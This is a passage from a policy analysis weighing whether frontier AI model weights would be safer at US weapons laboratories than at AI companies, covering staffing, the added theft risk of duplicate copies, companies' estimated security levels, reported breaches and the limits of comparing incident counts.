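Having many users is less of a problem than it seems if they can't reach the weight files, but each account still gives an intruder another chance to attack the software around the model or collect its answers for distillation. CSIS also notes that every new partner or cloud connection adds a way in, and that the unclassified systems around the weapons networks are not tightly sealed.

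Staffing could be harder. AI Frontiers reports that by some measures almost half of top AI researchers originally came from China. The ban on Chinese citizens at the weapons laboratories could keep some of them out, and background checks on the others can take months or years. Some of the engineers who know a model best might be unable to help protect it at a laboratory, and others might not want to move there.

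Perhaps the most important objection is that if a company keeps its own copy of the weights, giving a laboratory another can only increase the chance of theft, however good the laboratory's security is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 10 percent chance of stealing the company's copy in a given year and an independent 2 percent chance of stealing the laboratory's. The chance of losing at least one copy is then 11.8 percent, up from 10 percent, even though the company's copy is five times as likely to be stolen as the laboratory's.

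Keeping a model's weights at a laboratory would reduce the risk only if the laboratory's copy replaced less secure ones. That is hard to arrange for a model with millions of customers. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Replacing the less secure copies is easier for an unreleased model that a developer uses for its own research, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

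Even then, concentrating the best models in one place could attract more determined attackers. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* argues that a single project would probably make weights harder for China to steal, but might prompt China to try harder. The threat exists wherever the weights are kept, though. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) already treats data centres that train frontier models as targets for capable states and sophisticated insiders.

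The case for keeping model weights at the laboratories is therefore reasonable when the model is unreleased and kept on an isolated network, with few administrators and no less-protected copy elsewhere. The case is weak when the developer also runs the model on internet-connected servers, unless the laboratory needs it for classified work and accepts the extra risk.

### What is known about the companies

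Companies publish more about their security plans than about the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with safety policies and identifies protecting weights as a common element, but these commitments are not evidence that the protection works.

Anthropic has said it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including organized criminals and corporate spies, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. This level of protection roughly corresponds to SL3. Anthropic's policy for that standard did not promise protection from state programmes that specifically target the company.

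Outside estimates are similar. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most AI companies at SL2 or SL3, and a more recent blog post, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put the leading ones at roughly SL3. These estimates are informed guesses. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, companies don't state their level publicly, and some researchers still kept weights on their own machines and laptops.

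*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about its technology. It also describes unauthorized users who reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. The paper does not say that anyone copied weights in either breach. Using a model gives an intruder much less than a copy of its weights would, because the company can close the account.

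The companies seem to be about two security levels short of what they would need against the most determined states. The laboratories have some advantages at those higher levels, but they have no public score.

### Why incident counts cannot rank them

The laboratories have a much longer list of known lapses than the AI companies, but this is weak evidence about where weights would be safer. The department records events that a company might not, such as a forbidden phone in a secure room. The laboratories also have decades of history and large workforces, while most frontier AI companies are young.

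Differences in detection rates distort the comparison further. Suppose a laboratory has 10 lapses and finds 9, while a company has 50 and finds 5. The laboratory would report almost twice as many lapses as the company, even though the company had five times as many. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the comparison can't be corrected for them.

Some of the most serious thefts may never appear in either count. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. An organization with no reported theft may be secure or lucky, or it may have failed to notice a theft.

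A fairer comparison would have the same team of skilled attackers try to steal a worthless one-terabyte file from a laboratory and from a company, first as outsiders and then with an ordinary employee's access. The test would measure how much of the file they got out and how long it took anyone to notice. RAND already includes attempts to steal weights among its SL4 measures.
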